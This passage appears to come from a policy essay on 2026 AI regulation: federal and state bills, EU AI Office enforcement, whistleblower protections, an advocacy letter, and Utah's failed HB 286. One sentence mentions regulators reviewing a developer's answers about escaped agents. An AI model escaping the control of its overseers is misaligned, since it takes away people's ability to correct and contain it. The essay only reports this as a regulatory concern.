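Both House texts would leave general liability law in place, so families could still sue over a chatbot, though liability does less to prevent a catastrophe. The EU's AI Office accepts whistleblower reports of any alleged violation of the AI Act, from a missing label to an undisclosed security breach. California's whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on critical safety incidents.

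Groups focused on present harms and groups focused on catastrophic risks both support these tools. In a letter dated September 16, 2026, and posted by ARI (2026), twenty organizations asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Future of Life Institute. They urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Their minimum demands all concerned advanced models, and they described further safety rules for children's chatbots as important but not part of that minimum.

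### Where the two really compete

The division of effort is clearest in how legislators use their time, and they have sometimes put present harms first. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, canceled a session planned for before the August 2026 recess because he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By September he was again considering a session while negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk.

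Present harms and catastrophic risks also compete for regulators' staff. The EU's AI Office supervises the most capable models, and it also enforces the labelling rules and the nudification ban when the same company makes the model and the product. An official reviewing Anthropic's answers about escaped agents has less time to test Grok's image filters. National authorities do some of the work, and a government can hire inspectors more easily than it can add days to a legislative session. In Britain, the department that proposed the cyber bill no longer exists, and another has had to take over the bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

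Political bargains can do more damage than either shortage. The June draft would have set a national standard for frontier models while overriding California's law on training data and part of its law on watermarks. Neither law has much to do with mass death, and someone concerned only with catastrophe might have accepted losing them in exchange for the standard. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws.

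Addressing both dangers in one bill carries a different risk, which is that the measures against both can fail together, as Fiefia found in Utah. His HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The whole bill, including the child protection requirement, died in the state Senate. Fiefia, who has since won a state Senate seat, intends to reintroduce it.
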